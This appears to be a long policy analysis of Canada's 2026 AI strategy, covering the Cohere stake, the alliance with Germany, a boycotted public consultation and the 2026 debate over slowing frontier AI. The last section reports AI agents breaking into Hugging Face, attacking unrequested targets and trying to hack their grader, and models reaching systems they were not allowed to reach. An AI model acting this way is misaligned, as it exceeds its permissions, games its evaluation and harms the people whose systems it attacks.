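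Unlike a subsidy, buying shares at a fair price leaves the government with an asset worth $1.6 billion, though taxpayers bear the risk that the shares lose value. Carney said that all Canadians will share in Cohere's success. That is true, but if the company doubled in value, the gain would be only roughly $40 per Canadian.

Cohere may not have needed Ottawa's money if private investors were willing to supply most of the $7 billion. The government's contribution was its conditions, which matter most if Cohere would otherwise have moved to the United States or built its data centres there. Paying in stages gives the government some power to enforce those conditions. That power will shrink after the last payment, when its 4.5 percent stake won't be enough to stop the other owners from selling the company.

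The investment is better suited to competing on product sales than to building the best model. Carney's office expects Cohere to develop "far more advanced models", but $7 billion is about US$5 billion, which the four American technology companies spend in two and a half days. For the investment to succeed, enough banks, ministries and armies must be willing to pay for a supplier that isn't American or Chinese. The American order against Anthropic's models probably helped Cohere more than any Canadian programme has. Cohere's main competitors for those customers may be free models that a bank can download and run itself.

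Some Canadian technology executives dislike the whole approach. Shelby Austin, who runs Arteria AI, said that Canada should "let the market decide who's going to be successful", according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. Jack Newton, who heads the legal software company Clio, has made similar comments. Companies like theirs compete with Cohere for engineers and get little from a federal stake in it. The government could answer that market forces often move Canadian companies to California, but this is a better argument for rules on where companies keep their headquarters than for choosing one company.

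The strategy makes the federal government an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies. A contract with a federal department gives a small company revenue and a customer it can cite to foreign buyers. Government purchasing is also a better test of a product than investment, because officials have to use what they buy. The contract helps only if the product is good enough that the department would want to renew, and a preference for Canadian suppliers makes that harder to judge.

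The 2026 budget went further in competing with the United States. *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the budget's Canada Growth Incentive is meant to "level the playing field" for entrepreneurs who wanted a response to an American tax break. The American rule lets founders and early investors avoid tax on much of the profit when they sell shares in a small company. Matching it could be worthwhile if a Canadian founder was about to move for tax reasons. But the government has attributed such moves mostly to customers and capital, which a tax break for founders affects only indirectly. Founders who would have stayed anyway will also get the tax break.

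### Allies or smaller rivals?

The government's "build-partner-buy" rule is to build key capabilities in Canada whenever possible, and otherwise to develop them with trusted allies or buy what is already on the market. Canada is building data centres, partnering with Germany on models and buying chips. The rule is sensible, but the hard part is deciding which capabilities are key, and the government doesn't explain how it does that. One way would be to ask how long Canada could manage without a supplier and how long it would take to replace that supplier.

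The main partnership is the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. Members are supposed to share models and infrastructure, raise capital, do research together and develop shared tests for AI systems. Canada wants more countries to join. The strategy describes AI as "a game of scale" dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. A group of middle powers could offer a developer a much larger market than any one of them could alone.

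*Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in April, and that Carney announced the federal investment as he welcomed European Union leaders to a summit in Montréal. When reporters asked him in June about offering an alternative to American technology companies, Carney said he didn't see this as a "winner-take-all" strategy. He thought like-minded countries could reach critical mass in a few areas, including language models.

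Canada's subsidy rules work against the alliance. Under the Compute Access Fund, a German-owned supplier gets the same 50 percent rate as an American one, even though Germany is Canada's closest partner in sovereign AI. If Germany adopted Canada's definition of a sovereign supplier, Cohere would count as foreign there. Canada also wants the alliance to open foreign government contracts to Canadian champions, while favouring Canadian suppliers at home. If every member did this, the alliance would have little to share. Giving members' companies the higher rate in one another's programmes would be a cheap fix.

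Sovereignty is an alternative to racing in some parts of the policy but not in others. Canada would lose nothing if Germany and Japan also had backups for their hospitals' AI systems. But only a few companies can become the world's preferred suppliers of trusted AI, so if Canada, France and Japan each fund their own companies to become one, they are racing one another. At the launch, the Prime Minister's Office began its news release with a "global race to secure the talent, infrastructure, and innovation" of the future, and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly spoke of helping Canadian industry to "compete and win".

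Even buying backups involves some competition while chips are scarce, because an order from Canada can delay one from Germany. The allies could reduce this competition by ordering together or lending each other capacity in an emergency. These would be good early tests of whether the alliance does more than promote exports.

### Jobs, deadlines and electricity

Opposition parties and outside experts mostly criticized what the strategy left out. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, called it "very ambitious" but "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that the lack of deadlines was one of its biggest blind spots and that nobody could tell who was responsible for carrying out the strategy.

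A senior official told reporters that the government expects most results by 2031, when the plan ends. That date doesn't help anyone judge in 2028 whether the plan is on course. The government has since done better with Cohere, whose promises include numbers, a date and regular reports. The government could publish the same for its own programmes.

The government expects AI adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 but gave no estimate of how many it might destroy, even when reporters repeatedly asked officials for one. The industry department later told Global News that there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption" and that the net effect was highly uncertain. It added, without naming a study, that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations AI could affect and in those it couldn't.

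A confident estimate of job losses would probably have been wrong, but the same uncertainty applies to the forecast of 250,000 new jobs. If the government can't predict the net effect, it shouldn't publish a forecast of the gains alone. Past employment figures are also weak evidence about the effects of a plan to raise the share of businesses that use AI to 60 percent.

Conservatives also doubted the promise of up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people. Lantsman said she didn't believe it, given that Canada had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January, Global News reported. Both figures can be true, because the government can pay for summer jobs and student placements while the wider economy loses jobs. Her argument is stronger as an objection to counting a four-month placement as a job.

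Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, objected to "rushing ahead, with no brakes" and wanted strong regulation first. In Perspectives Journal, Lee criticises Canada's approach for favouring short-term commercial gain. The terms of the Compute Access Fund fit that description, since companies need a plan to sell something before they can apply. The government is also paying for research with no immediate product, and will raise the number of researchers in its Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme from 130 to nearly 200, but the commercial programmes are much larger.

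Business groups wanted the strategy to be more commercial. Laurent Carbonneau, vice-president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, complained that the government had spread its priorities too broadly and given no clear roadmap for building globally competitive companies. That was a reasonable complaint in June, because nine programmes were sharing $2.3 billion. Since the Cohere investment, a stronger criticism is that the government has put too much money into a single company.

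Protests against data centres may slow the plan more than any of these critics will. Opponents fear higher electricity bills and heavy water use. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 23 organisations, including Anthropic, Bell, Cohere, Google and Meta, signed a federal accord in September 2026 promising that their data centres wouldn't raise power prices or waste water. The promise about prices will be hard to check, because many things affect an electricity bill. A province could protect households more reliably by charging data centres the full cost of the new power lines and plants they need.

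Canada as a whole has one of the cleanest grids in the world, as the government points out when asked about emissions. But York University researchers found that more than 90 percent of planned AI data centre projects are in Alberta, which relies on a comparatively high-emissions grid, according to Global News. Most of the clean power that Ottawa advertises to investors is in Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia, which have begun to restrict large data centres' access to it. Canada intends to double its electricity system by 2050, two decades after it wants the 850 megawatts.

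## The 2025 consultation and the groups that refused to take part

On 26 September 2025 Canada's government announced that it would spend October consulting the public on its next AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". More than 160 organisations and experts refused to take part, partly because they thought the government had invented the urgency.

### The task force and the survey

For the sprint, Solomon appointed a 28-member AI Strategy Task Force, whose members would consult their own networks and report in November. Anyone else could answer an online survey from 1 to 31 October.

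Critics called the task force "industry-dominated". Judging by the job titles in the Government of Canada's (2025) announcement, 12 members worked for companies or investment firms, and three more led organisations that promote start-ups or technology companies. Seven were academics. The others included a student, a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the head of the First Nations Technology Council and an executive from LawZero, Bengio's safety non-profit. Business therefore had a narrow majority, and human rights and civil liberties organisations had no seats. *Canada’s AI strategy risks further propagating anti-Black racism*, an editorial in The Tribune, a McGill student newspaper, notes that 60 Black scholars publicly objected to their underrepresentation.

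Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, was one of the four members assigned to safety and public trust. She knows far more than most people about how AI systems fail, but her company has an interest in how strictly the government regulates them.

The survey had 26 open-ended questions under eight headings. Seven questions were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian AI companies, and three were about safety and trust. One asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Own the Podium is Canada's programme for winning Olympic medals, so the wording clearly presents AI as a race. Another asked about "the key barriers to AI adoption", which assumes that more adoption is good. A third asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies" while addressing their risks. Respondents who thought the public was right to distrust AI would have had to reject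 the question's premise.

The survey had questions on security risks and on teaching people to recognise AI's biases, but none on job losses, the environmental effects of data centres or the use of artists' work to train AI. Many respondents raised these subjects anyway.

### What 11,300 people told the government

Solomon's department, ISED, published its summary of the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), in early February. The consultation was the largest in the department's history, with 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 people and organisations. About 300 more sent letters and policy papers.

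The respondents volunteered, so they weren't a cross-section of the country. Among the 1,860 who named their sector, 35 percent worked in technology. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6 percent of those who gave a location. Of the 3,146 who gave their age group, four were under 18.

The department used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers by theme and sentiment, and staff checked the results at several stages. The department took some of the summary's text directly from the models' output. It says the system put at least 90 percent of responses in the right category, so more than 6,000 could be in the wrong one. Random errors on that scale could easily hide an unusual opinion, though not a popular one. Outside experts suggested ways to look for minority views, but the summary gives no figures for how many people held any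 view.

According to the summary, respondents wanted Canada to keep its researchers, build computing capacity under Canadian control and help its AI companies grow. They also asked for independent audits, clear labels on AI systems, penalties for companies that break the rules, and consent and payment for creators. Many thought generative AI was overhyped. The department wrote that respondents overall favoured a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach".

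BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* tried to supply the missing numbers by searching the published answers for keywords. Terms for economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and terms for harms in 34.6 percent. Ethical harms came up in 32 percent, environmental harms in 27 percent and productivity in only 21 percent. These figures measure which subjects people mentioned, not their opinions, since a person who mentions "ethics" may be complaining that Canada talks about it too much. "Environment" was among the most frequent words, and some respondents presumably meant the business environment. Even so, harms came up strikingly often for a survey that asked mostly about growth.

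Michael Geist found a different fault with the summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), he compared it with the task force's 32 reports, using AI summaries of his own, and found that the government had softened its experts' advice. Several had warned that Canada was too slow, and some thought that government grants protected companies from having to find customers. The experts agreed that trust mattered but disagreed about regulation, which some feared would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The government's summary mostly left out these disagreements, and so omitted some of the case for racing as well as some of the case against it.

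### Was the urgency contrived?

Solomon said in September that Canada needed to "update and move quickly" and must not wait (Medicine Hat News, 2025). The official announcement cited new technological capabilities and "profound geopolitical shifts" as reasons, and said the strategy would help build the strongest economy in the G7. Many task force members evidently agreed with Solomon. Geist writes that their reports describe a world in which fast countries lead and hesitant ones end up regulating what others have built.

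The open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), called this "contrived urgency". It first appeared in October, and a version dated 6 November listed 41 organisations and 123 individuals as signatories, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections, YWCA Canada, PEN Canada, Women's Shelters Canada and several of the academics who had criticised AIDA. By March the letter had 275 signatories.

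The groups demanded that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey to remove its bias towards business. They said they would not participate until then, because they believed the government wanted public approval for a decision it had already made. Many of them had taken part in the discussions on AIDA and felt that officials had ignored them.

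The letter accepts that AI can be useful in particular cases. Its argument is that Canadians should decide whether each use is worth its human, environmental and democratic costs, and that this takes longer than a month. It lists ten kinds of harm:

- worse pay and conditions for workers
- damage to the environment
- violations of Indigenous peoples' rights
- automated racism
- abuse of women and girls
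- exclusion of LGBTQ people
- harm to mental health and critical thinking
- loss of privacy and security
- exclusion of disabled people
- the spread of false information

Some of the letter's evidence is strong. A Dutch court ruled that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights, and students in several Canadian cities have used AI to make fake sexual images of classmates. Other claims are weaker. For example, the charge that AI implicitly promotes eugenics rests largely on the beliefs of prominent AI advocates rather than on what AI systems do. The letter also leaves out the danger that people could lose control of very advanced AI. Critics concerned about that danger did have a voice on the task force, through LawZero.

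If the strategy adds about $100 billion a year to GDP, as the government hopes, delaying all of its benefits by three months would have cost Canada up to $25 billion, though the real cost would probably have been much lower.

The government took the extra time anyway. BetaKit reports that Solomon's office had planned to release the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out on 4 June 2026. The department took about three months to summarize October's answers. If it had accepted answers until 2 February and worked at the same speed, it would have finished the summary in early May. Officials could already have started drafting the strategy from the task force's reports and would have had a month left to revise it, so the extension might not have delayed the release at all.

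In October 2025 the government presumably didn't know it would be five months late, so poor planning could explain the deadline as well as bad faith could. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa calls the timelines "simply unrealistic" and notes that the public never got an extension. The letter's stronger claim, that the outcome was already decided, is harder to prove. The government published the answers and every task force report, which let BetaKit and Geist check its summary. It could still have ignored what people told it, but publishing the material makes that easier to detect.

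A short deadline also affects some groups more than others. A large company can ask its lobbyists to write a submission in a week, but a women's shelter might have to take someone away from helping residents.

### A consultation of their own

The critics launched the People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association was among the organisations that announced it (Carolino, 2026, *People's Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*). The informal working group that ran the project included Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer and senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance.

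The main difference from the sprint was that the organisers asked "whether–and how–" Canada should adopt and govern AI, as BCCLA's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI Today* (2026) puts it, while the government had asked only how. People could send a basic or more technical submission or hold a meeting in their community, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). The organisers supplied background reading and a guide to running meetings. They extended the original deadline of 15 March to 23 March, which gave people 61 days, about twice as long as the sprint.

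They received 65 submissions, 12 of them from local meetings, and sent them to Carney, Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly on 30 March. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that several were about lost jobs and income, and several mentioned the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and transparency about its use in immigration, policing and national security. One local meeting suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. A Vancouver parents' group complained that people discuss AI as if it were inevitable. Marita (2026), who helped with one of the 12 group submissions, looked through some of the others and found that many raised the same subjects, including regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment.

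The 65 submissions were far fewer than the 11,300 survey responses, though some represented whole groups and took much more work than a survey answer. They are useful as a collection of arguments that the government's questions had discouraged, especially arguments for not using AI at all, but they can't show what most Canadians think.

The submissions probably came too late to change the strategy much. By the spring, Solomon was telling The Logic that the strategy was "ready to go". The organisers had promised to publish the submissions on 2 February, the deadline they had wanted from the government, but were eight weeks late. The delay supports their point that groups with little money need time, but it also meant their best evidence reached the government when the strategy was nearly written.

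### Refusing or joining

Another coalition tried to change the process from within. At the end of October, it called for a Civil Society and Communities Council to work alongside the task force, as Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* (2025) reports. Supporters included the Ontario Nonprofit Network and The Dais, a policy institute. The coalition also wanted regular contact with marginalised communities and a "Public Benefit and Equity Test" for every recommendation on AI, covering effects on communities, workers, the environment and data, as well as who would be accountable.

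A council could have commented on drafts while they were still easy to change. But its members would have had to accept the government's timetable and its assumption that Canada should speed up AI adoption. The government could also have ignored their advice and then cited their presence as proof that it had listened.

Refusing to take part let the other groups reject that assumption, and it drew press attention. But it was a weak way to pressure the government, because nobody notices who hasn't answered an open survey, and the government still got a record number of responses. A boycott works better against a body that needs particular members, but no member of the task force seems to have resigned over the letter.

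Some organisations did both. OpenMedia signed the letter but also sent the government a submission based on 3,020 responses from its supporters. It wrote that they didn't want rules designed only to encourage innovation and adoption. CUPE had a researcher on the task force, while one of its locals signed the letter and its national president endorsed the People's Consultation. This was probably the best approach for a large organisation, because it took little effort and put the same arguments in the official record and in the newspapers.

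The government still received the refusing groups' arguments, because other people made them. The official summary has a section on submissions from non-governmental organisations, which asked for independent audits, human rights protections and safeguards for marginalised groups.

Taking part did not guarantee success either. CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, contributed to the sprint and later found 16 of its 31 recommendations in the strategy. The government had mostly accepted the advice that matched its existing plans. It included four of CIPPIC's five recommendations on innovation but only three of its nine on how to legislate.

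### Did the critics change the strategy?

The government rejected all three of the letter's demands and kept the deadline, the task force and the survey. The letter said more about harms than remedies, so a comparison with AI for All also has to include what people asked for in the People's Consultation and the campaign for a council.

| What critics wanted | What AI for All offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
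| Stronger privacy law | A new law with a fundamental right to privacy | Granted |
| Action against sexual deepfakes | Online safety laws and legal tools for victims | Granted |
| Protection from harmful chatbots | Laws to make conversations with chatbots safe | Granted |
| Mandatory transparency | A promise to "work on" it | Reworded |
| Independent audits | Government evaluations and a certification programme | Reworded |
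| Human rights assessments of public sector AI | Human oversight and the government's existing gender and diversity analysis | Reworded |
| Laws to protect workers | Training, "pro-worker" technology and tracking of AI's effects on jobs | Reworded |
| Limits on environmental damage | Clean power and environmental standards | Reworded |
| Indigenous control over data | Support for Indigenous-led projects and shared training standards | Reworded |
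| A right to refuse AI | A principle that people should decide when to use it | Reworded |
| An end to unpaid use of creators' work | $50 million to help creators use AI | Absent |
| A tax on companies that gain from AI | Nothing | Absent |
| A civil society council | Nothing | Absent |

In the reworded items, the government generally accepted the goal but left out the legal duty. Some of these items could still become law. For example, on 23 July the Government of Canada (2026) opened a public consultation on AI transparency. Carney has also launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, according to ISED, but it would meet the campaign's request only if community groups had seats and could comment before the government made decisions.

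The three granted items are poor evidence of the critics' influence, because Trudeau's privacy and online harms bills had already addressed much of the same subject matter, and Tumbler Ridge had made chatbots a more urgent issue. The strategy's title also predates the letter. Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy* quotes Solomon saying "AI is for all" when he announced the sprint, and public trust was already one of the sprint's eight themes.

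The move towards trust could also have come from opinion polls. The letter cites polls from before the protest in which half of Canadians saw AI as a threat and 85 percent wanted governments to regulate it. The government's strategy cites similar findings that Canadians were almost evenly divided on whether AI was good for society (34 percent) or harmful (36 percent), and that half considered it a threat to humanity. Any government that wanted more people to use AI would have had to respond to these concerns.

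The government and its critics interpret the polls differently. The government emphasises that people know too little about AI, since fewer than four in ten say they have moderate or high knowledge of it. It offers free training as well as new laws. The critics think people distrust AI because nothing protects them from it. The national averages in the strategy can't settle this, but a survey that compared trust among people with similar knowledge and different legal protection would help.

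Showing that the refusal mattered would require a promise that only the refusing groups had asked for and that appeared after their letter. No item in the table clearly meets both conditions. The letter may have had more effect on whom officials spoke to. In his foreword to the strategy, Solomon says the government also heard from Indigenous leaders, arts organisations, and labour and environmental groups, several of which the letter had described as missing. His office told BetaKit that it was still working to involve underrepresented groups. But some of these conversations might have happened without the letter.

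Critics mostly disliked the resulting strategy, including some who hadn't joined the refusal. CIPPIC praised its support for skills, computing and open-source AI but called it "legally thin", because people can't enforce a promise of trust in court. Bert Blundon, president of the National Union of Public and General Employees, said strong legislation was missing (NUPGE, *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy*, 2026). World Press Freedom Canada (2026) urged the government to protect news and other content from AI companies.

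The government couldn't have satisfied all of the groups. CIPPIC wants a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let AI developers copy works for analysis without asking each owner. Many publishers and writers oppose it.

### Who speaks for the public?

Supporters of the government can rightly object that the letter's signatories represented organised groups rather than Canadians in general. Most of the individuals who signed were academics, and nobody elected the organisations to speak for the country. The task force and the survey did not represent Canadians in general either, because Solomon chose the task force and the survey attracted a disproportionate number of technology workers.

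Polls are a better guide to public opinion. They show that most Canadians share the critics' wish for regulation, although it is easy to support regulation in a poll that doesn't mention costs. Fewer share the letter's view of AI as a "demonstrated detriment to society". About a third of Canadians think AI is harmful, and more than a third already use it.

Organised groups can still know things that a poll would miss. Few people in a random sample of 1,000 will have had an immigration application rejected with the help of an algorithm, but a legal clinic for refugees may see such cases every week. A government should listen to the clinic because of what it knows, whether or not most Canadians agree with it. For the same reason, it should listen to a manufacturer that can explain why an AI system failed on the factory floor.

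Neither consultation let ordinary people study the subject before giving their views. A third project, Gen(Z)AI, came closer. From November 2025 to April 2026, it brought young people together with experts at forums in Toronto, Montréal, Vancouver and Halifax, and ran an online discussion. Participants wanted privacy, safety, transparency and accountability to come first in AI. The government could do something similar for adults by choosing a few hundred people by lot and paying them for their time. It would have to let them discuss whether Canada should use AI for a given purpose, as well as how to use more of it.

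## Calls to slow frontier AI in 2026, and Canada's answer

The groups that refused to join Canada's 2025 consultation wanted the country to take more time over AI. In September 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies also asked for more time, though they were worried about losing control of AI rather than privacy or workers' pay. They proposed "pacing the frontier", slowing the development of the most capable models by agreement among companies or governments.

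### From a resignation to a White House accord

Support for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down but weren't asking anyone to do so yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab could risk slowing down alone.

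In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). He added that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

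A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

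Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". President Trump disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that two days after the essay, Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy". In another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster".

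The point about China is serious, and Amodei accepts that the United States shouldn't lose its lead because of a slowdown. The hoax charge is much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach, and a company has little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless. Amodei bases his argument on these incidents, though they don't prove the claim Trump was mocking, that AI will destroy the world.

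Trump and executives from the same companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies that build frontier models are supposed to monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's controls don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

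### What a slowdown would take

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to one of them immediately. It will give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Altman promised to do the same. In the other two steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

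Public appeals alone have failed to slow AI labs before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. As Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Each company had reason to doubt the others would stop.

If the penalties for cheating on a slowdown are weak, inspections must be very good. As an invented example, suppose a company gains 10 if it secretly carries on while its rivals slow down, and loses 30 if they find out. Cheating benefits the company on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. If discovery brings only embarrassment, a loss of 2, the chance has to be above 83 percent.

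Evaluators inside a company would have a good chance of noticing a large secret training run, because it uses a lot of computing power and involves many employees. They would find it harder to judge whether progress was too fast. A limit on computing power is easy to state, but better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. The usefulness of a limit on test scores would depend on the quality of the tests. China is unlikely to let METR's staff work inside DeepSeek, and Washington is just as unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to OpenAI.

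Penalties and inspections also create a legal problem in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. A promise not to develop better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

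Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. Companies that each decide for themselves run little legal risk but can't rely on one another to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, which would be the most reliable option but also the most likely to be illegal. Safety may not be a defence, because the US Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

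On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs have no internal documents and rely on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that he knew the risk. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

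The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement to limit output, since they show only agreement with an essay. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Much may depend on what they discussed, because sharing a test for biological weapons knowledge is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates.

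AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They may not need one for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already lets them cooperate in several ways. Lawyers hadn't settled the matter by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown deserved special protection.

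Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also take the decision away from the companies, but Congress hadn't passed one by December.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules a red flag. He said that a few Silicon Valley companies shouldn't set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei was already familiar with the charge and had defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in a long post in August, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, also accuses him of using fear to crush his competition.

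The charge fits the plan's requirements for outside auditors, safety teams and board committees better than it fits the limit on the most capable models. Small rivals might not be able to afford those requirements unless the government exempts them, as New York does, whereas the limit holds back the leading companies.

Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, similarly objected that calls for a slowdown serve American AI companies because they come from "those at the top of the class". Whether he is right depends on how AI development is limited. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale and the best French one 80, and both would normally gain 20 points a year. The French company would match today's best American model in one year. If every company may gain only 5 points a year, that will take four years. But if the limit applies only to models above 100, the French company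 still needs one year and can then compete on equal terms.

Amodei seems to have in mind something closer to the limit Lescure fears. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Lescure therefore has good grounds for suspicion, though his own government also has an interest, since it wants French AI companies to catch up. Other Europeans were more welcoming. On the same day, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how Europe could support their efforts.

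The leading AI companies could also profit from a slowdown without excluding anyone. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because its rivals do. If they all slowed down together, they could save much of that money while customers kept paying for the current models. This is one reason such agreements raise antitrust concerns even when the people making them are sincere.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People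 Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Such an assembly would be hard to capture but would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

None of this makes the danger less real. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason not to let him write the rules, but it doesn't justify ignoring what he says about his own company's models. Bengio and other academics, who have no frontier lab to protect, have warned of similar dangers for years. Gomez has interests too. Cohere mostly sells models well below the frontier, so a limit on the most capable ones would hardly affect it and might help it, while compulsory audits would cost it money. The "multi-stakeholder approach" he favours could answer his objection if it gave smaller companies and independent researchers a vote, but he hasn't said who would enforce the result.

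### Is slowing down enough?

David Krueger, who teaches at the Université de Montréal and belongs to Mila, welcomed the calls for a slowdown but thinks they are far too weak. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," he told CTV News (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, 2026). He wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

Amodei thinks one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But if learning to control superintelligence took ten years of research, a two-year delay would only postpone the problem. Krueger's proposal doesn't depend on guessing how long that research will take. A ban on training more powerful models might also be easier to check than a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors would only have to find out whether training was happening.

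Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is true, safety researchers could work for a long time without more capable models. This also supports Krueger, though Amodei does not intend it to.

But a moratorium needs even more international agreement than a slowdown does. If China refused to join, Western governments would have to choose between giving up the moratorium and letting China take the lead. The harm from delay also grows each year. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and AI that speeds up medical research could spare other families the same loss. A moratorium with conditions for ending it would be easier to defend, though governments would have to agree on the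 conditions.

Bengio also doubts that companies can race safely. He told AFP that humanity is "losing control" and needs guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (*‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026)). He worries most about agents that can break into any company's computers, or form personal bonds with people and persuade them to act against their own interests. In October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open appeal to the labs' staff.

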